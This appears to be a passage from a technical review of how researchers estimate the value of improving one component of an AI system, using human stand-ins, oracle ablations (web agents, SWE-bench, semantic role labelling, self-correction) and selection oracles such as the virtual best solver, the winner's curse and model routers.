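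The phone results also contradict the more pessimistic Dundee forecast that speech would suit only people who needed their hands free, though that forecast was about systems controlled by speech alone. When Murray and colleagues let six people move the cursor by touching the screen, composition speed rose from 5.11 to 7.85 words per minute. They recommended combining speech with touch or a mouse, as phones now do with speech and touch. The simulations were a better guide to which parts of the job people should do by voice than to how fast the whole job would go.

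### People in place of parts of a vision system

In these dictation studies a person replaced the whole recogniser, but vision researchers have also used people to replace single stages of a program, to find out which stage limited its performance. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) studied programs that find people in photographs. Such a program extracts simple features from the image, uses them to detect body parts, scores how plausibly the parts are arranged, and then considers the context and discards duplicate detections. They built many hybrid detectors, in which human subjects did some stages and the machine did the others. On difficult sets of photographs, part detection was the weakest stage. People also did better than the machine at using context and discarding duplicates, but replacing the machine's judgement of spatial arrangement made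 no consistent difference.

In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding*, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to a program that labels every region of an image, detects the objects and classifies the scene. The program was a *conditional random field* (CRF), a model that combines scores from many sources and looks for the set of labels that best fits them all. For example, one source scores how likely a small segment is to be grass, and another scores how well the objects fit the type of scene. The researchers replaced one source at a time with human judgements or the correct answers, or removed it. They retrained the model after each change so that it would not still be adapted to its old inputs.

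Information about which kinds of object tend to appear together had a negligible effect on all three tasks, as did information about which objects belong in which scenes. Human object detection improved the results. The whole system also did better with human labels for small segments, even though people who saw the segments in isolation labelled only 72.2% of them correctly, which was substantially worse than the machine.

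Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a component's value even when the stand-in is a person. The likely explanation is that human mistakes overlapped less with those of the other sources, so the model could correct more of them. An oracle with perfect labels could not have revealed this. Mottaghi and colleagues studied how the human labels differed, used what they learned to design a better machine component, and improved on the best published accuracy. This is unusually direct evidence that a human stand-in can lead to a working method, because the same team ran the proxy experiment and built the replacement.

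Nushi and colleagues studied a captioning program that was already in real-world use, and they wanted to know which repair to make first. Errors can grow or disappear as they pass through a chain of components, so counting the mistakes at each stage would not have led them to start with the final ranking step.

None of these studies predicted how the field would change. Convolutional neural networks, which learn their own image features from labelled examples, soon displaced the older detectors. Parikh and Zitnick's result loosely fits this history, since the improvement came from better recognition of what an image patch contains. But the new detectors had no separate stage for finding body parts, so nobody can measure how much of the gain came from finding them better. Later captioning systems used a single network trained to go from image to text, so researchers no longer had to choose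 between repairing the detector and repairing the ranker.

The finding about overall room for improvement stayed valid longer than the finding about where the bottleneck was. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) compared the best detectors of its time with a new human baseline and found that they needed a tenfold improvement to match it. This kind of estimate remains valid when the design changes because it depends only on the inputs and outputs of the whole system, whereas an estimate for one component applies only while engineers divide the work among components in the same way.

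### Factored cognition

Some plans for supervising advanced AI depend on a division of labour that nobody has yet shown to work. In *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of an AI system, and a new system learns to imitate the combined result. Repeating this should produce steadily more capable systems, provided that hard problems can be split into pieces that someone can solve without seeing the rest. The research organisation Ought called this condition *factored cognition* and tested it on people. Owain Evans explained on the forum LessWrong that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to find out whether IDA, debate and related approaches were viable.

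In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) split the job of checking an argument into single steps. Each argument supported a true or false claim about a film review and formed a tree, with the main claim at the root and the supporting claims and quotations below it. A participant judged one step without seeing the review or the rest of the tree. The organisers then combined the judgements, reasoning that an argument for a false claim should contain at least one bad step.

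People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. With one or two levels of supporting argument, the combined judgements did better than chance across a range of settings, so people with almost no context could use some of the information in the supporting arguments. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

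Disagreement between evaluators is damaging because errors accumulate over the steps of an argument. Suppose a valid argument has seven steps and each evaluator wrongly rejects a good step 10% of the time. If a single rejection defeats the argument, it passes with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Requiring two rejections would let more valid arguments pass, but also false ones with a single bad step. Asking several people about each step helps only when their mistakes are independent. If a step is ambiguous without the review, everyone may misread it in the same way.

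Language models have since made much longer decompositions practical. In 2021 OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise a book by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People could check each step without reading the book. A few of the model's summaries were as good as human ones, but on average they were clearly worse. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their 20-disk version took 1,048,575 moves. Each model call produced one move, and the system chose each move by a vote among repeated calls, which corrected mistakes before they could accumulate.

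That is far beyond anything Ought could have organised with human participants, but it doesn't settle Ought's question. A known procedure divides the puzzle into identical steps, each with one right answer. Judging an argument about a film review has neither property. The book summaries are closer to Ought's task, and their weaknesses are closer to its results, because a reader of one passage cannot know which details will matter later. Models can now read an entire review at once, so they have less need to work from fragments. The case for fragments is strongest where a supervisor cannot check the whole, which is the situation Ought had in mind.

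### What a person adds and lacks

A person who stands in for a machine brings common sense that the machine may not have. A typist can tell from the sentence which of two similar-sounding words the speaker meant, and a hidden assistant who receives a muddled request can usually guess its purpose. *Researching interactions between humans and machines* (2022) warns that the method partly turns communication with a machine into communication with another human, and that it can create false expectations of what machines can do. People also speak differently to a computer than to a person, so Cohen and Oviatt advise the hidden assistant not to reply too intelligently.

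This matters less when the experimenter is not trying to predict the machine's behavior. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (2026) used a hidden operator as the study partner for two groups. One group believed their partner was a human and heard a natural voice, while the other believed it was a computer and heard a synthetic one. The purpose of the simulation was to keep everything else identical, so it didn't matter that no such computer existed.

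People are also slow. In Green and Wei-Haas's study, students simulating a home banking service stored common replies under single keys to keep up the illusion. Several teams needed a second wizard to look up what to send. When the wizard and the user typed at the same moment, their letters mixed on both screens. Delays also change what the experiment measures, because users who get no answer start to repeat themselves. Every session occupies at least one wizard, which is partly why the Dundee experiments whose reports give a number had between two and 22 participants. The same limit applied to people standing in for AI debaters, who could never have produced as many debates as training a model requires.

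A machine's mistakes are the hardest thing for a person to imitate. Researchers can add random wrong words to a typist's output until its error rate matches a real speech recogniser's, but those words are easy to notice. A recogniser's errors tend to sound like the right words and may read plausibly. To simulate them well, researchers need a sample of them, which requires at least a rough version of the machine. Kelley's approach provides that version, because researchers build an early system and the wizard handles only its failures.

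## Replacing one component with the right answer

Hiring people to act out a component is slow and expensive. For many tasks, though, a dataset already records the component's correct output, and a researcher can feed that output to the rest of the system automatically. This experiment, called an *oracle ablation*, in effect replaces a component with a perfect one, whereas an ordinary ablation removes a component to see how much the system depends on it.

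As with the search stage in the opening example, the researcher runs the system with and without the correct output for one component and treats the rise in the score as the value of fixing that component. Deciding what counts as the correct output is the hard part, because an oracle can easily do more than the component's job. For example, an oracle for a search stage that supplies only the paragraph containing the answer also does some of the reading. Each of the four cases below began with an oracle result, and researchers later tried to get the same gain without the oracle.

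### Locating elements on web pages

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as renting a truck, by operating a website. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes SeeAct, a web agent built around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. At each step the model receives a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. Another stage, called *grounding*, has to turn this description into a click on one of the hundreds of elements on the page. The best automatic method gave the model multiple-choice lists of elements taken from the page's HTML code. For the oracle, human annotators picked the element the description referred to.

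On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 37.8% with the multiple-choice method and 51.1% with human grounding, a difference of 12 tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on saved copies of the pages, where it had to reproduce a reference sequence of actions exactly, and the scores were 3.3% and 13.3%. Human grounding therefore raised the success rate by about a third on the live sites and quadrupled it on the saved pages. The live test is the better guide, because there are often several ways to complete a task and only one counts on the saved pages.

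Later that year, several of the same researchers built a better grounding component. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, trained a model, UGround, on 10 million interface elements from 1.3 million screenshots. It takes a screenshot and a description of an element and returns the coordinates to click. On ScreenSpot, a test of pointing at interface elements, it was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 53.4% for SeeClick, the best earlier model.

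The whole agent improved much less. The table shows how often agents with GPT-4 as the planner chose the correct element on saved web pages.

| Grounding method | Correct element |
|---|---|
| SeeClick | 29.6% |
| Multiple choice from HTML | 42.3% |
| UGround | 44.8% |
| Human annotators (oracle, on 90 of the tasks) | 69.6% |

UGround was far better than SeeClick, but only slightly better than the multiple-choice method that SeeAct already had. It closed 2.5 points of the 27.3-point gap between that method and the oracle, or about 9%. This figure is rough because the oracle score comes from a smaller set of tasks. In a separate test on live websites, Gou and colleagues compared UGround with an agent that chose elements from HTML. With UGround, the success rate was higher when GPT-4 was the planner (23.1% versus 21.1%) but lower with the newer GPT-4o (19.2% versus 22.1%), although the UGround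 agents completed more of the key steps with both planners.

Gou and colleagues examined a sample of the remaining failures and found that most were planning errors, usually because the planner had described the wrong element. This is hard to reconcile with the oracle result. If human grounding raises accuracy to about 70%, nearly half of UGround's errors should be grounding errors. The two studies may have distinguished planning errors from grounding errors differently. Gou and colleagues counted a description too vague to identify a single element as a planning error. SeeAct's annotators had to work out what the model intended, which a person can often do from a vague description. If they did, the human oracle was also correcting some planning errors, and no component that relied on the description alone could have reached 70%.

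UGround also had an advantage that the oracle test didn't measure. It works from screenshots alone, so it can operate software whose underlying code is missing or badly labelled.

### Finding the files to edit

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and must write a change that passes the project's tests. The models of the time could not read that much code at once, so a keyword search selected some files for them. In the oracle condition, the models instead received the files a human programmer had edited to resolve the issue.

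Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues with keyword search and 4.8% with the oracle files. But the oracle files were not the best possible input. When Jimenez and colleagues hid everything in them except the code within 15 lines of the real edits, Claude 2's score rose to 5.9%. The full files may have contained too much text for the model to handle, though the shortened version also showed it roughly where the fix belonged. The researchers also point out that the oracle files may leave out code a programmer would need to read to understand the problem.

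Better search did not bring Claude 2 any closer to the oracle score. Suppose the model succeeds 4.8% of the time when the search finds all the edited files and never succeeds otherwise. The table compares the scores we would then expect with the actual scores as the limit on retrieved text increases, measured in tokens (the words and fragments of words that language models process).

| Limit on retrieved text | Issues with all edited files found | Predicted score | Actual score |
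|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 26.1% | 1.3% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 tokens | 39.8% | 1.9% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 tokens | 45.9% | 2.2% | 1.22% |

The search found more of the right files as the limit rose, but it also brought in more irrelevant code, and Claude 2's score fell.

The oracle made a bigger relative difference to SWE-Llama 13b, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this task, raising its score from 0.70% to 3.97%. But every file in its training examples had needed editing, so the model had learned to edit whatever it received. Some of the gain came from giving it input that matched those examples.

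In 2024 the same group released SWE-agent, which lets a model search the project, open files, make changes and run the code before submitting an answer. With GPT-4 it resolved about 12.5% of the full benchmark without any hint about which files to edit. GPT-4 had previously scored 1.3% with keyword search and 3.4% with the shortened oracle files, so the agent's gain over keyword search was more than five times the gain from the oracle files.

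Researchers now often report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that people selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes an open-weight program for repairing software, is one example. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had resolved 80.9% of the issues, and stronger models have appeared since. The subset is easier than the full benchmark, and newer models may have seen some of the published fixes during training, but neither fact comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 80%.

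The oracle result still showed that finding the right files was not the original design's only obstacle, since Claude 2 failed on 95% of the issues even when it had them. But an oracle ablation can only measure the value of components the system already has. The original design had no step for running the code and trying again, so perfecting its search stage could not have shown how much such a step would help.

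### Parse trees and semantic roles

*Semantic role labelling* means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. In "Sumitomo financed the acquisition from Sears", a system should label Sumitomo as the financer and the acquisition as the thing financed, and recognise that "from Sears" belongs with "the acquisition". Researchers long assumed that this required a *parse*, a tree that shows how words group into phrases, but by 2017 neural networks that used no parses were beating systems that did. *Deep Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2017) presented the best of these networks and then examined whether parses could still improve it.

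Their network assigns a probability to each possible label for each word, and a search finds the best sequence of labels. They added a penalty for every labelled phrase that did not match a phrase in the parse, which let them test different parses without retraining the network. The scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds.

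| Parses | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 82.7 |
| From one of the best parsers available | 83.2 |
| Correct parses, from human annotators (oracle) | 85.0 |

The existing parser recovered 0.5 of the 2.3 points, or 22%. On separate test data from the same newspaper, it added only 0.2 points. An older parser made the results worse when the penalty was large, because the system then relied on that parser's mistakes.

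The oracle may have understated the value of syntax, since the penalty used only phrase boundaries and ignored the rest of the parse. He and colleagues suggested that training a network on parsing and role labelling together might work better. *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (Strubell, Verga and colleagues, 2018) did this with a network called LISA. Components called attention heads determine which other words the network draws on when it processes a word. Strubell and colleagues trained one head to pick out the word that each word depends on grammatically, so LISA produces its own parse. It can also use a parse from another program.

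LISA beat the previous best system by 2.5 points on newspaper text and by more than 3.5 on other kinds of text. The 2.5 points are close to the gain the oracle experiment had predicted, but LISA also used a different type of network, so the improvement can't be credited to syntax alone. *Syntax for Semantic Role Labeling, To Be, Or Not To Be* (He, Li and colleagues, 2018) also reported the best results at the time with a system that used syntax, on a version of the task that labels single words instead of phrases.

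This advantage shrank once networks could learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. When Strubell and colleagues used word representations from ELMo, a model pretrained on such text, LISA's lead over the best comparable system fell to about 1 point on newspaper text and 2 points on other text. In 2019 Peng Shi and Jimmy Lin built a role labeller that used BERT, a larger pretrained model, and no parses. It scored nearly 89 on the newspaper test set, about 4 points more than the best 2017 system, which had scored 84.6. By comparison, perfect parses had added 2.3 points on the development data.

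BERT had probably learned from pretraining much of the information a parse would have provided. The 2017 estimate may have been accurate for the system it was based on, but it was a poor reason to spend years improving parsers for this purpose, because a more general method soon did the same job.

### Labels that tell a model when to stop

In *self-correction*, a language model reviews its own answer and revises it if it finds a mistake. Several early studies reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that the experimenters in two of these studies had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions once it was correct. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,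 and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy after revision equals the original accuracy, plus the share of answers the model changes from wrong to right, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. Stopping revision whenever the answer is correct makes the last term zero, so revision cannot lower accuracy.

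Even random guessing would look like self-correction under these conditions. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Suppose a program guessed at random among the other four options, then guessed again among the remaining three if the answer key showed it was still wrong. It would correct half of these answers, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so a procedure that cannot recognise mistakes could have produced nearly all of its gain.

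A weak baseline can also make revision look more effective than it is. In another study that Huang and colleagues re-examined, revision raised the score on a writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but the revision instructions were more informative than the original ones. When Huang and colleagues gave the model complete instructions at the start, it scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

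Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two of Google's Gemini models to revise their answers without access to the answer key. Fine-tuning a model on examples of successful corrections had achieved little, partly because the model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Their method, SCoRe, first trains the model to give good second answers while keeping its first answers close to the original model's. It then rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for fixing a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The table's percentages are of all problems in MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

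| Test and model | First answer correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Second answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| MATH, after training | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval, after training | 52.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 64.6 |

On MATH, revision lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 after, a change of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model had mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, a decision that the earlier studies made using the answer key. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers.

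By these figures, revision would gain 5.8 points on MATH and 15.2 on HumanEval if an answer key kept the trained model from changing any right answers to wrong ones. Without the key, the model gained 4.4 and 12.2 points, or 76% and 80% as much.

Kumar and colleagues still relied on an oracle during training. They used correct answers to calculate the rewards, which limits the method to tasks where such answers exist. The 4.4-point gain on MATH is also a generous estimate of the benefit of revision. A model trained to give the best possible single answer scored 61.8%, only 2.6 points below the model trained to revise, which needed two attempts per problem.

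Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), also learn from rewards for answers that a program can check. They reason at length in writing before they answer, and often notice an error and change their approach without being told they were wrong. The finding that language models could not correct their own reasoning was therefore about models that had not been trained to do so. It is hard to tell how much of the newer models' performance comes from self-correction, because they revise within a single response and give no separate first answer to score.

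### What became of the four estimates

The table compares each oracle result with the first attempt to obtain the gain without an oracle.

| Case | Baseline | Oracle | Without the oracle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents, correct element | 42.3% | 69.6% | 44.8% (UGround) | Gain partly realised |
| Code repair, GPT-4 | 1.3% | 3.4% | about 12.5% (SWE-agent) | Ceiling exceeded |
| Semantic role labelling, F1 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 83.2 (automatic parses) | Later reached by another route, pretraining |
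| Self-correction, GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% (no answer key) | Gain absent without the oracle |

Where the system kept its original division of labour, the replacement recovered little of the gap (0.09 of it for web agents, 0.22 for role labelling and −0.14 for self-correction). The large improvements came from changes that the oracle tests didn't cover, such as letting a model run code, pretraining it on more text, or training it specifically to revise. The oracle scores were therefore too high as predictions of a new component's effect and too low as limits on future performance.

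Four well-known cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. The best search system on FRAMES closed most of its gap, though it too had changed the original design.

### Estimates from a single model

An oracle ablation usually tests the models available at the time, and developers may replace them before anyone finishes the missing component. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (Xu, Li and Ma, October 2026) measured how much the result depends on the model.

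Xu and colleagues' task uses 16 images. One is a codebook that assigns a two-letter code to each of five colours and five head shapes. Another shows two characters holding different objects, and the other 14 are distractors. The model has to find the two characters, look up the codes for their colours and head shapes, and give the resulting code names in the right order. Xu and colleagues tested 72 versions of the task under four conditions: with no help, with a typed copy of the codebook, with a typed description of the two characters, and with both. This is a *factorial* design because it covers every combination of the two oracles.

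| Model | No help | Codebook | Characters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 33.3% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 18.1% | 95.8% | 100% |

The description of the characters raised exact accuracy by 54.6 points on average. The copy of the codebook lowered it by 6.0, mainly because the models more often left out the required line introducing their final answer. When scoring ignores this formatting requirement, the codebook raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. An oracle changes the prompt as well as the information in it, so researchers should check whether a drop in the score reflects worse answers or only worse formatting. The factorial design also shows that the codebook added 2.8 points for models that already had the description, which testing the codebook alone would have missed.

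Nobody has yet built a component that supplies these descriptions reliably. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to describe the two characters, the models got both descriptions completely right only 49.1% of the time. A model that wrote its own descriptions and then used them would probably do little better than the 45.8% that the models averaged without help, ignoring formatting. The oracle descriptions also appeared as text just before the question, so some of the gain may have come from their format and position.

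The average gain of 54.6 points combines gains of 36.1 points for GPT-4.1, 52.8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 75.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. Two of these gains fall outside the average's 95% confidence interval of 46.3 to 63.0. This is possible because Xu and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the test items while keeping the same three models. The interval shows how much the average might change with different items, but not how much a fourth model might gain.

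Adding one model's gain to another model's baseline can even give an impossible score. Adding GPT-4.1-mini's gain of 75.0 points to GPT-4.1's baseline would make 138.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's score with the description, 95.8%, would have been a much better prediction, since it was only about four points below GPT-4.1's. All three models could do the rest of the task almost perfectly, so each model's gain was close to the gap between its baseline and 100%, and the model with the highest baseline gained the least.

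In other tasks, stronger models gain more. On SWE-bench, replacing keyword search with the shortened oracle files added 0.9 points for ChatGPT-3.5, 4.0 for Claude 2 and 5.6 for Claude 3 Opus. The models still had to write the fix, which was difficult for all of them, and the stronger models made better use of the right code. Self-correction with an answer key showed both patterns. GPT-4 gained less than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K (2.0 points against 8.4), where it had few errors left to fix. It gained more on HotpotQA (10 points against 3), where questions require combining several facts, but that comparison used only 100 questions.

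As models improve, a missing component tends to become less valuable if they learn to do its job themselves, and more valuable if they get better at everything that follows it. An oracle test on one model can't show which is happening. Running the same test on an older and a newer model would at least show whether the gain is growing or shrinking, which matters to anyone who expects to spend a year building the component.

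## Choosing the best candidate with hindsight

A *selection oracle* takes several solvers, models or answers that already exist and picks the best one for each problem after seeing the results. It takes much less work than the oracles in the previous section, because a researcher who has stored every candidate's score on every problem only has to average the highest score for each problem. Many papers report this average as the headroom for a real selector, a program that would have to choose without seeing the results.

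### The virtual best solver

Selection oracles are common in research on hard search problems such as satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Different SAT programs, called solvers, do well on different formulas, and their running times can differ enormously. The *single best solver* does best overall on a set of training problems. The *virtual best solver* is an imaginary program that always runs the best solver for each problem and spends no time choosing it. These are the baseline and ceiling for real selectors, which predict the best solver from features of the problem, such as its number of variables.

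*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) reports how much of the gap real selectors closed in two public contests. The 2015 winner closed about 63% on average across 13 sets of problems, and the 2017 winner closed 62% across 11 sets, most of them new. These shares are far larger than those of the replacement components in the previous section. But the two weakest entries in 2017 did worse than the single best solver, with average shares of −110% and −151%. The 2017 winner was also lucky on one set of problems, where it closed 97.5% of the gap. It managed this in fewer than 1% of later runs with different random seeds, and with its median score on that set it would have finished third.

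The published results also allow a rough test of whether the size of the oracle gap predicts anything. The table groups the 2015 problem sets by how many times faster the virtual best solver was than the single best solver.

| Speed-up from perfect selection | Problem sets | Share of the gap closed by the median entry |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 413 times | 4 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 25 to 37 times | 5 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
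| 10 to 22 times | 4 | 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.77 |

Selectors closed a larger share of the gap where the gap was larger. The pattern was weaker in the eight 2017 sets that measured running time. The median entry closed 51% to 75% of the gap on the five sets with a potential speed-up of at least 25 times, and 23% to 49% on the other three. Perhaps the largest speed-ups arise where the single best solver fails on a whole class of problems, which a selector can easily learn to recognise.

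Even a selector that always chose correctly could do worse than the virtual best solver, because it has to spend time examining the problem first. On some industrial SAT formulas, computing certain features takes more than half the time limit.

### When only one system gets the oracle

Some selectors first choose a family of algorithms and then a member of that family. Researchers often evaluate the first choice by assuming that the second is perfect. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (Zhang, Tang and Zhu, 2026) works out when this assumption changes the result of a comparison.

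Let P be a system's score when an oracle makes the second choice, and E its score when its own selector does. The system's loss from giving up the oracle is G = P − E. For two systems,

E₁ − E₂ = (P₁ − G₁) − (P₂ − G₂) = (P₁ − P₂) − (G₁ − G₂)

The real advantage of the first system equals its advantage with the oracle minus the difference between the two losses. Equal losses cancel, but the losses differ when only one of the systems is "flat", meaning each family has only one member. A flat system has no second choice to make, so its loss is zero and the oracle helps only the other system.

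Zhang and colleagues compared two-step systems with flat ones on five benchmarks. Three involve choosing a machine-learning method for a table of data, and two involve choosing a solver for logic or constraint problems. They tried two ways of choosing the family on each benchmark, which gave ten comparisons. The table shows the results for one of these ways, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Advantage with the oracle | Loss without it | Real advantage |
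|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| TabRepo | 0.047 | 0.051 | −0.004 |
| TALENT | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| MAXSAT-PMS-2016 | 0.022 | 0.025 | −0.003 |
| PROTEUS-2014 | 0.333 | 0.136 | 0.197 |

Across all the two-step systems, the loss ranged from 0.012 to about 0.13. On PROTEUS-2014, an apparent advantage of 33 points shrank to 20. In four of the ten comparisons, the two on TabRepo and the two on MAXSAT-PMS-2016, the two-step system won only with the oracle. Without it, the system lost all four, but three of them by less than half a point, so those three are better read as ties.

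Larger oracle advantages were more likely to survive here too. All four advantages above 0.1 kept between 30% and 59% of their original size. The other six were below 0.05, and each either changed sign or shrank to less than 0.003.

The oracle can also favour the wrong family. Suppose the best member of family A would score 0.9 on a problem, but the selector usually picks a member that scores 0.6. In family B, the best member would score 0.8 and the selector's pick scores 0.75. The oracle ranks family A higher, even though family B would score higher with the real selector. Zhang and colleagues found that a different family would have given a better real result for between 23% and 56% of problems, depending on the system. When they trained the first step on the scores the second step could actually achieve, the complete system improved on four of the five benchmarks.

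They also estimated the losses from held-out training data and subtracted them from the oracle scores. This correction predicted the right winner in all four reversals. However, it requires a working second-step selector, and anyone who has one can test the complete system directly.

### The winner's curse

On one of the 2015 problem sets where the median entry closed none of the gap, the formulas were random and most of the best solvers made random choices as they searched. Each solver ran only once on each formula, so a solver could look like the best choice for a formula because of a lucky run, and every such run counted toward the virtual best solver's score. Lindauer and colleagues advised researchers to stop using this set.

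This is an example of the *winner's curse*. A measured result combines a candidate's true quality with luck, so picking the highest result favours lucky candidates. The effect can produce headroom even when the candidates contain no information about the right answer. *Oracle headroom without signal* (2026) considers this case for estimating heart rates from thermal imaging. The oracle's error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of candidate estimates. If the estimates are random numbers between 40 and 180 beats per minute and the true rate is 110, a single estimate is wrong by 35 beats on average, but the closest of 13 is wrong by only 5.

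Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban measured how much of an apparent oracle gap between language models came from luck (*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, 2026). They trained five copies of a model that reads images and text, changing only the random seed, and had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. A copy "covered" a problem if at least 10% of its answers were correct, which meant at least two of the 16. Choosing the best copy for each problem raised coverage by 0.113 over using the best single copy for every problem.

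The researchers then tested whether the copies had different strengths. For each problem, they shuffled all 80 results and reassigned 16 to each of the five copies. This kept the problem's difficulty unchanged but removed any connection between a copy and its results. The oracle gap after shuffling averaged 0.096, so chance alone could produce 85% of the original gap. The original gap was not significantly larger than the shuffled ones (p = 0.074). A second version, which also preserved each copy's total number of correct answers, gave a similar result (p = 0.063).

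Two further checks gave much smaller gaps. When Cakiroglu and colleagues chose the best copy using eight of each copy's answers and scored it on its other eight, the gap was 0.020. When they collected 64 new answers per copy, the gap fell from 0.113 to 0.058, of which chance could produce 0.047. Increasing the number of copies from two to five raised the gap by 0.058, and re-dealing reproduced 0.051 of that increase.

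The copies may still have differed, because the tests detected a true gap of about 0.05 in only half of the simulations. Subtracting the re-dealt average from the measured gap also underestimates the true gap, often by a factor of three or more. A researcher who finds no significant difference with 16 answers per model should collect more answers before giving up on the idea.

### Whether a router can find the specialists

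A router has to choose a model before any has answered. Its choice affects coverage only on problems that some models cover and others don't. Let D be the proportion of such problems, *e* the proportion of them on which the router picks a model that fails, and L the oracle's advantage over the best single model. The oracle never fails on these problems, so the router's coverage is D*e* below the oracle's, and its gain over the best single model is L − D*e*. The router helps only if *e* is below L/D.

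For the five copies, D was 0.233 and L was 0.113, so a router had to be wrong on fewer than 48% of the problems where the choice mattered to raise coverage. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained three routers on the question text. The routers had error rates of 52%, 50% and 41%, and they changed coverage by −0.008, −0.004 and +0.017. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and two more routers that also used the images did no better.

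To check that a router could work at all, Cakiroglu and colleagues altered the stored results so that a fixed feature of each question determined which copy was best at it. A router then recovered 0.079 of the 0.146 oracle gap, or 54%. So the earlier failure was not simply due to weak routers. But the router still missed almost half of the oracle's advantage, even though the specialisation was designed to be predictable.

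They also created real specialists by training models for longer and on two different datasets. Each model did better on its own dataset, and the re-dealing tests detected the difference. Sending each question to the model trained on its dataset still gained nothing at the 10% threshold, because the stronger model passed this low threshold more often on both datasets. At a 70% threshold, the gain was 0.019, with a confidence interval starting at zero. Even real and predictable specialisation may therefore not improve results on the researcher's chosen measure.

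In another case the headroom was large, but the simplest way of using it failed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference*, made 12 variants of the language model Qwen3-8B by switching off some of its internal activations during text generation. On 2,556 test items about using software tools, an oracle that picked the best variant for each item scored 6.87 points higher than the unmodified model. The variant that had done best on the training items, when used for every test item, scored 0.11 points lower than the unmodified model, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.60 to 0.38.

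Choosing separately for each item can succeed where a fixed choice fails. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, a trained selector recovered 4.27 of the 11.99 points of headroom, or 36%. But the selector worked on stored outputs, and the researchers had not established that a live system would have all the same information in time. Some of the headroom may be luck. When they ran the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B twice on 128 questions with the same settings, the scores differed on four questions, so a modification that had no effect would sometimes appear to help.

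### Repeated sampling

The candidates can also be many answers from one model to the same question. Luck matters less here, because an answer that is right by luck is still right, and a system that recognises correct answers can select it. A router cannot select lucky answers, because it has to predict how good a model's next answer will be.

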